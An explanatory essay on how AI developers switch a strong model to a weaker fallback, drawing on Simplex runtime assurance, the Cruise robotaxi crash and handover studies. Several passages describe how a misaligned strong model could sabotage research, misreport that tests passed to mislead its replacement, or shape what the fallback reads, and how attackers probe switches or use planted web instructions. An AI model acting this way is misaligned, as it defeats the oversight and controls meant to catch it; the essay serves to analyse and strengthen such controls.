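When users switch back from the fallback model, Anthropic advises them to edit their previous message, which often prevents another fallback. Editing is less likely to help if the cause is a file that stays in the conversation. For developers, Anthropic marks the point in a response where one model takes over from another, but it does not mark later responses that go straight to the fallback model. To identify those, developers have to read the field that names the answering model.

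### The model itself

Separate systems run the safety checks, and the strong model does not decide their results. It can still affect the switch through what it writes, because Anthropic's classifiers also check its output. An agent can also use its tools to start further model calls, which don't inherit the main request's fallback settings, so the developer has to configure them separately.

A model can gain from influencing the switch only if it has aims its developers didn't intend. If a misaligned model wanted to sabotage safety research, deferring to Opus 4.8 would pass the test, because Opus 4.8 continued sabotage far less often than Mythos 5 in UK AISI's tests. But Fable's triggers respond to dangerous subjects such as exploit writing, and sabotage of ordinary work might never set one off. A system that waits for the strong model to report a problem offers even less protection, because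 it depends on the honesty of the model under suspicion.

Anthropic also considered how its June safeguards might affect the model's welfare. Early prototypes of the hidden limits caused repeated reasoning failures and, according to the system card, apparent distress. The version Anthropic launched did not increase apparent distress. Mythos 5 preferred the visible fallback that replaced it, but still expressed some concerns.

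It is hard to know how much weight to give that preference, because the same card reports that Mythos 5 is unusually sceptical of its self-reports and repeatedly asks for them to be checked against evidence of its internal states. The reasoning failures are easier to interpret. Weakening a model while it works can damage its reasoning in ways the developer didn't intend, whereas deferring passes the request to a model that is working normally.

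### Visible and hidden switches

A company can publish the rule for a switch without telling users when the rule affects them. Anthropic did this with its hidden limits. OpenAI did much the same with sensitive conversations, and its announced rule was narrower than the one Turley later described.

Codex users had a similar problem in February 2026. One subscriber noticed that the tool had become much slower and felt different, so they turned on its logs and saw GPT-5.2 listed as the answering model. Their forum post, *GPT-5.3-Codex being silently routed to GPT-5.2?* (2026), adds that it happened again even though they had verified their identity with OpenAI. The post doesn't establish why OpenAI rerouted the account or whether it did so by mistake, but OpenAI acknowledged that its system might occasionally flag legitimate work. At first, only an alpha version of its command-line tool showed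 a notice of rerouting.

Hiding a switch makes it harder to get around. An attacker who is told about the switch knows that one wording failed and can try another. An attacker who isn't told has to work out from the answer whether a switch happened, and how hard that is depends on the subject. Someone who asks for an exploit can quickly test it by running it, but someone who asks how to train a large model may need weeks and a lot of computing power to discover that the advice was poor. A hidden switch therefore protects much better against a rival AI developer than against a hacker.

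But an honest user has to test the answer in the same way. Secrecy works best on subjects where bad answers are hard to detect, and an honest user loses most by trusting a bad answer on those same subjects. Hidden limits also create work for users whose requests the company doesn't limit. In the earlier example, the person who builds training software would have to double-check the 80% of answers that Fable had not weakened, because they look the same as the weakened ones. Anthropic justified hidden limits by saying they had very few false positives, which leaves out this extra checking.

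Hidden changes also make ordinary faults harder to diagnose. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes a fault in August 2025 that sent about 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers with the wrong configuration, a number that rose after a later change. Many users had problems while others saw none, so their reports were contradictory. A label with the model's name wouldn't have exposed this fault, since the requests still went to Sonnet 4. But if Anthropic had also been weakening some answers on purpose, everyone would have had one more possible cause to rule out.

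A company can make a visible safeguard harder to probe. Anthropic charges for some refusals to disrupt coordinated attacks. The charge alone is a weak deterrent. At Fable 5's launch price of $10 per million tokens read, 10,000 refused requests of 400 tokens each would cost $40, and most cybersecurity refusals are free. Anthropic also keeps all traffic on its Mythos-class models for 30 days, partly to detect attacks spread over many requests. Keeping the traffic probably helps more, since a long series of failed attempts is easier to recognise than any one of them.

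For most deferrals, the system should tell users that it switched models but keep the details of the trigger private. Users need to know which model answered and roughly why, but they don't need the classifier's score or the words that set it off. Anthropic's developer documentation now describes a marker that usually gives the category of danger and the names of both models, which outside testers previously didn't have. OpenAI's 2025 arrangement, in which ChatGPT named the active model only when asked, was much less useful because users had to suspect a switch before they would think to ask.

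## Taking over in the middle of a task

Telling users about a switch doesn't help much if the weaker model can't safely finish the work it takes over. Suppose an agent has moved half of a company's customer records to a new database when a classifier triggers a switch to the weaker model. That model then has to complete or undo a plan it didn't make. Engineers who design control systems for aircraft and factories have worked on such handovers for decades. They can use one of their methods to prove that a backup controller always takes over while it can still prevent an accident.

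### A simple backup for a complex controller

That method, the Simplex architecture, has three parts. An advanced controller does the job well, but nobody has proved that it is safe. A baseline controller performs less well but is simple enough that engineers can prove it keeps the system safe. A decision module monitors the system and gives control to the baseline controller before the advanced one can cause an accident.

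*A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) presents Simplex as a way to install new software in factories and defence systems without stopping them. In one demonstration, a computer kept a rod balanced on its end (an inverted pendulum) while audience members rewrote the control software. They could add any bug they liked, but their changes could improve the control and not degrade it.

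In *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, Sha (2008) explains the idea with two programs that sort a list. One is fast but unverified, and the other is slow but verified. A small checking program lets the fast one rearrange the items but not add, change or delete any, and then confirms that the list is in order. If the fast program is wrong or late, the slow one sorts the list instead, so the result is always correct.

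A command to an aircraft is harder to check, because nobody may know the correct command at that moment. But the decision module only has to work out whether the baseline controller could still keep the aircraft safe after the command. Sha gives the Boeing 777 as a real example. It has a complex normal controller and a simpler secondary one, which uses control laws from the older 747 that had been in service for more than 25 years. Under its normal controller, the 777 should stay within the conditions that the secondary one can handle.

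### Braking before a wall

An accident can become unavoidable before anything has visibly gone wrong. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2022), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, give the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving toward it at 100 miles per hour. The car hasn't crashed, but it can no longer stop in time. The decision module therefore has to switch to the baseline controller while the car is still in a recoverable state, meaning a position and speed from which that controller can avoid the wall.

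Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Simplex Architecture*, work out the recoverable states for a vehicle whose baseline controller simply brakes as hard as it can. If the vehicle's speed is v and its maximum deceleration is a, it stops within a distance of

d = v² / 2a.

A state is recoverable if d is less than the distance to the nearest obstacle.

A car that travels at 20 metres per second (72 km/h) and can brake at 5 metres per second squared needs 40 metres to stop. Suppose the decision module checks the car every half-second, in which time it covers 10 metres. When a wall is 60 metres away, the advanced controller can hold that speed for another half-second, because that leaves 50 metres. At 50 metres, another half-second would leave exactly 40 metres and no margin, so the module switches controllers and the car stops 10 metres short of the wall. If the module waited until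 the wall was 30 metres away, the car would hit it at 10 metres per second.

The safety argument then takes four steps:

1. The car starts in a recoverable state.
2. If the advanced controller's next command leads to another recoverable state, the decision module allows it.
3. If the command doesn't, the baseline controller takes over, and its own command leads to another recoverable state.
4. The car is therefore always in a recoverable state, and no crash is a recoverable state, so the car never crashes.

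In symbols, let R be the set of recoverable states, U the set of unsafe states, β(s) the baseline controller's command in state s, and f the function that gives the next state. The argument requires that

if s is in R, then f(s, β(s)) is also in R, and R and U have no state in common.

The argument doesn't depend on how the advanced controller works, so the controller could be a neural network or a person. Hobbs and colleagues, for example, describe a student F-16 pilot who passed out during a tight turn in May 2016. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. An automatic system then levelled the wings and pulled up, and the aircraft recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

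The argument depends on an accurate description of the car. If a wet road halves the car's braking to 2.5 metres per second squared, it needs 80 metres to stop. A decision module that still assumed a dry road would switch at 50 metres, and the car would hit the wall at about 12 metres per second.

### Checking the backup's plan instead of the backup

Verifying a baseline controller can be very difficult when the system is complicated. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) removes the need to verify it, so the baseline controller can be an unverified neural network.

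At every step, the backup writes a complete plan that starts with the advanced controller's next command and should end in a state where the system can safely stay indefinitely, such as parked at the side of the road. The decision module simulates the plan. If it is safe, the module stores it and carries out the first command. If it is unsafe, or the simulation takes too long, the module discards the plan and continues with the last one that passed.

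In the car example, the plan at 60 metres is to keep going for half a second and then brake to a halt, and it passes the check. At 50 metres, the same plan would take the car right up to the wall, so it fails, and the module follows the rest of the stored plan, which is to brake now. The system is safe because it always has a checked plan stored and replaces it only with another checked plan.

Mehmood and colleagues tested this on groups of simulated F-16s. When imperfect neural networks flew 15 aircraft across a circle on their own, two collided. With the decision module, all 15 crossed safely and stayed 1,500 feet apart. The guarantee holds only if there is a safe plan at the start, the decision module is correct and the model of the aircraft is accurate.

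Mehmood and colleagues acknowledge that a decision module could easily ensure safety by rejecting every new plan, but a car with such a module would never leave its parking space. They therefore also prove that the advanced controller stays in control throughout if all its commands are recoverable and the other two parts work as well as possible.

### Returning control

In the traditional Simplex design, the baseline controller stays in charge permanently after a switch. Phan and colleagues' Neural Simplex gives control back to the advanced controller when it is safe. One method is to simulate the advanced controller for a number of steps and return control only if it wouldn't cause another switch in that time. A simpler method is to wait until the system is far enough from the boundary of the recoverable states.

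Neural Simplex also retrains the advanced controller while the baseline controller is in charge, and penalises it for commands that would have been unrecoverable. Phan and colleagues tested this training method on controllers that balance a pendulum. Some controllers learned only from the baseline controller's safe commands, which replaced their own bad ones, and they still produced an unrecoverable command in each of 1,000 test runs. Controllers penalised for their own bad commands produced none.

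Anthropic's developer service tries the strong model again after about an hour on the weaker fallback model, whether or not the task has become safer. Classifiers check the new request, but nobody first simulates what the strong model would do.

### A robotaxi's fallback manoeuvre

A backup can also cause an accident if it acts in a situation it wasn't meant for. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi owned by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked too late to avoid her, ran over her and stopped. About a twentieth of a second later, it began to pull over to get out of traffic and dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 miles per hour.

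An investigation by the engineering consultancy Exponent, which Cruise gave to California regulators, found that the taxi's software had mistaken a frontal collision for a side one (Cruise, 2024). The software therefore treated the crash as less severe and made the taxi pull over instead of making an emergency stop. The taxi was already in the outermost lane and could have stayed there, but the edge of the lane was mislabelled on its map.

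The car pulled over to reach what the industry calls a minimal risk condition. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, points out that this is a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash, but not necessarily the least risky option. Pulling over makes sense for a car that is blocking traffic, but not for a car with a person underneath it. The software had lost track of the pedestrian, so it couldn't distinguish between these situations.

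Human oversight came too late to prevent the dragging. Remote staff connected within five seconds of the impact, but the taxi was already moving by then. Koopman argues that the taxi should have waited for their permission before moving. Exponent concluded that an alert human driver would have known about the impact and not driven on without investigating.

A further fallback stopped the taxi when the software detected a problem with the wheels, which were slipping because of the trapped pedestrian. According to Koopman, the taxi might otherwise have dragged her for up to 100 feet.

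Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* (2023) covered 950 units of the driverless software. Cruise wrote that the taxi would have stayed where it was with the updated software. NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, closed its investigation with an *ODI Resume* (2025), which notes that Cruise had since stopped operating.

We can't tell from one accident whether pulling over prevents more injuries than it causes, since a car stopped in traffic is also a hazard. Cruise's software was also switching between manoeuvres rather than between AI models. But an AI company has the same problem if it assumes that a usually safe response must be safe in the current situation. For example, stopping an agent is usually cautious, but stopping one while it is moving a hospital's records could leave them half moved.

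### What a language model fallback lacks

According to Sha, engineers have to verify that a simple backup works correctly, that it runs in time, and that faults in the complex component can't corrupt it. A language model fallback falls short on all three requirements.

Nobody has verified that Claude Opus 4.8 will correctly finish the tasks it takes over from Fable. Anthropic's tests are good evidence only that it is worse at building exploits. A weaker model also isn't simple in the way the 777's secondary controller is. That controller uses the 747's control laws, which engineers understand well, whereas Opus is a large neural network, much like the model it replaces.

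Black-Box Simplex would allow an unverified backup, but only if a program can predict where each plan leads. This is feasible for a car, because physics determines how it moves, but no program can reliably predict how a customer will react to an email or what an unfamiliar website will do with a form.

The system also has no computed set of states from which Opus could recover. Fable's classifiers look for dangerous subjects and don't estimate whether Opus could take over safely. In the database example, a classifier might trigger the switch just after the agent has deleted the old records and before it has checked the new ones. Switching one step earlier could be much safer, but nothing in the system times the switch that way.

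The strong model can't alter the fallback's parameters, but it can influence what the fallback reads. Unlike a car's baseline controller, which can measure speed and distance for itself, a language model learns about the task largely from the conversation, which the strong model partly wrote. If the strong model wrongly reported that all the tests had passed, the fallback may build on that mistake. If hidden instructions on a web page redirected the strong model, the fallback may read the same instructions, and some fallbacks are easier to redirect than the strong model.

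In Sha and colleagues' 1995 design, a replacement component can get information about the system from the old component or measure it directly. It then runs without controlling anything until its output has settled, and only then takes over. An AI company could similarly have the fallback inspect the files, run the tests and write down a plan before it can change anything. This would correct some false assumptions, but it wouldn't protect the fallback from hidden instructions in the files.

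For some harms, a company can get much closer to a real recoverable state. If an agent saves a copy of a database before every risky change, and the company has tested that it can restore the copy, it can always return the database to its earlier state. The copy plays a similar role to the stored plan in Black-Box Simplex. It doesn't help with actions that nobody can undo, such as sending an email, so those need a check beforehand, whichever model is in charge.

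### What Anthropic passes to the fallback

If a classifier stops Fable before it has written anything, the fallback model receives the same request. In a long agent task, that request normally includes the conversation so far, with earlier tool calls and their results, but not Fable's reasoning in a form that Opus can use. Anthropic says that only a few models can read that reasoning and that its service removes it for the others.

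If a classifier stops Fable partway through an answer, the handover depends on whether the developer streams the response (displays the text as Fable writes it).

| | Streamed | Not streamed |
|---|---|---|
| What the developer receives of the strong model's answer | Everything written before the stop | Nothing |
| What the fallback receives | The request and the partial text | Only the request |
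| What the fallback does | Continues from the partial text | Starts the answer again |

The fallback receives only the text of a partial answer, not the reasoning or tool calls, so it might be left with a sentence such as "I will now check the remaining accounts" and no record of whether the check took place. Anthropic tells developers to remove the stopped model's reasoning and its calls to their own tools when they send the next message. They keep calls to tools on Anthropic's servers only if the results came back.

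The replacement is more likely to make mistakes if it can't see the strong model's reasoning. For example, Fable may have decided to leave a folder alone because another program was using it, but never mentioned this in its answer. Hiding the reasoning can also make the system safer if the strong model is misaligned, because that model has one less way to influence its replacement, though it can still do so through the text.

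Streaming can also reduce the protection against misuse. In an invented example, a harmful task has a hard part, which the weaker model gets right 10% of the time, and an easy part, which it gets right 50% of the time. Working alone, it succeeds 5% of the time. If the strong model has already written the hard part when the weaker model takes over, that rises to 50%. The classifier may well stop the strong model long before this point, and the weaker model has its own safeguards. Still, a company that defers to prevent misuse would do better to discard the partial text, as Anthropic does for responses that aren't streamed. A harmless user would then have a short wait while the answer starts again.

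### When the fallback is overloaded

The proof for the car would fail if the brakes were sometimes unavailable. A language model fallback can be unavailable because too many people are using it or the developer has reached a usage limit. Anthropic then returns the original refusal and the name of a model the developer can try directly. It advises developers to reserve enough capacity on the fallback for the refusals they expect.

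A refusal is a safe result for someone who asked a dangerous question, but an agent that receives one in the middle of a task may stop with the work half done. The developer should plan for this, for example by having the program restore the saved copy or call a person. If the program automatically retries failed requests, the retries also need their own fallback setting. Anthropic warns that retries without one lose the fallback's protection on the requests most likely to need it.

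When developers choose their own fallback models, Anthropic's service generally rejects a request at the start if one of those models lacks a feature that the request uses. This check prevents some failed handovers, but a fallback that can accept the request may still be unable to do the work.

### Testing a real handover

A company might estimate the harm from a fallback by comparing records of each model doing the same task alone. This works for single questions, because the question stays the same whichever model answers it. In an agent task, each action changes what the agent sees next, so a weaker model that takes over partway may face a situation that appears in neither record.

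In *The Replay Gap*, Gonuguntla (2026) measured the effect of switching models in the middle of a task. An agent running on one of two small models, with 4 billion and 14 billion parameters, tried to fix real software bugs. Gonuguntla stopped each run at 30% and 70% of its length, rebuilt the software environment and gave the recorded history to the other model to continue. For comparison, the original model also continued from the same points. The study included about 900 runs.

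The table gives the results for tasks that the larger model started. A recorded step counts as valid if it came before the new run first differed from the original.

| Point of handover | Model that continued | Runs that departed from the original | Recorded steps still valid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | Larger | 53.3% | 73.8% |
| Early | Smaller | 97.8% | 8.0% |
| Late | Larger | 50.0% | 85.8% |
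| Late | Smaller | 83.3% | 39.4% |

When the smaller model took over early in a task, its first action differed from the recorded one 77% of the time, compared with 6% when the larger model continued. An evaluator relying on that record would therefore have judged the smaller model mostly on situations that did not arise when it was in control.

Gonuguntla also tried to predict the result of each handover from the second model's own record on the same task. Between 97% and 100% of the predictions were right, but only because nearly every run failed. In five cases, either the method predicted a success or the run succeeded, and the prediction was wrong each time. All five were handovers from the smaller model to the larger one, so they are only indirect evidence about deferral. The code changes that the smaller model produced after taking over are better evidence, and they bore almost no resemblance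 to the predicted ones.

Gonuguntla concludes that late handovers to a weaker model are far safer than early ones because the weaker model inherits more finished work, but the evidence is thin. Differences between the models' actions don't necessarily mean that the weaker model's actions were worse, and the smaller model failed the only task the larger one had solved, whether it took over early or late. Both models were weak, with success rates of 0 to 3%, and they ran on different technical set-ups, so the size of the effect may not carry over to a pair like Fable and Opus. A handover triggered for safety also can't be delayed until late in the task.

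Some of the loss may come from resuming unfinished work, even when the model doesn't change. *Switch-SWE* (2026) tested coding agents that left a task unfinished, worked on something else and then returned, with the same model throughout. Every agent solved fewer tasks than it did without the interruption, by 11.5 percentage points on average. A fallback that takes over another model's work is at a further disadvantage because it didn't make the original plan.

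Ordinary test scores may also be a poor guide to which model is best at resuming work. GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 solved similar shares of the tasks without interruptions (49.0% and 48.0%), but with interruptions GLM-5.3 solved 43.0% and Kimi K3 only 34.5%. Claude Opus 5 scored highest without interruptions, at 53.5%, but GLM-5.3 did best with them. A company that defers in the middle of tasks should therefore test each possible fallback on the strong model's real unfinished work.
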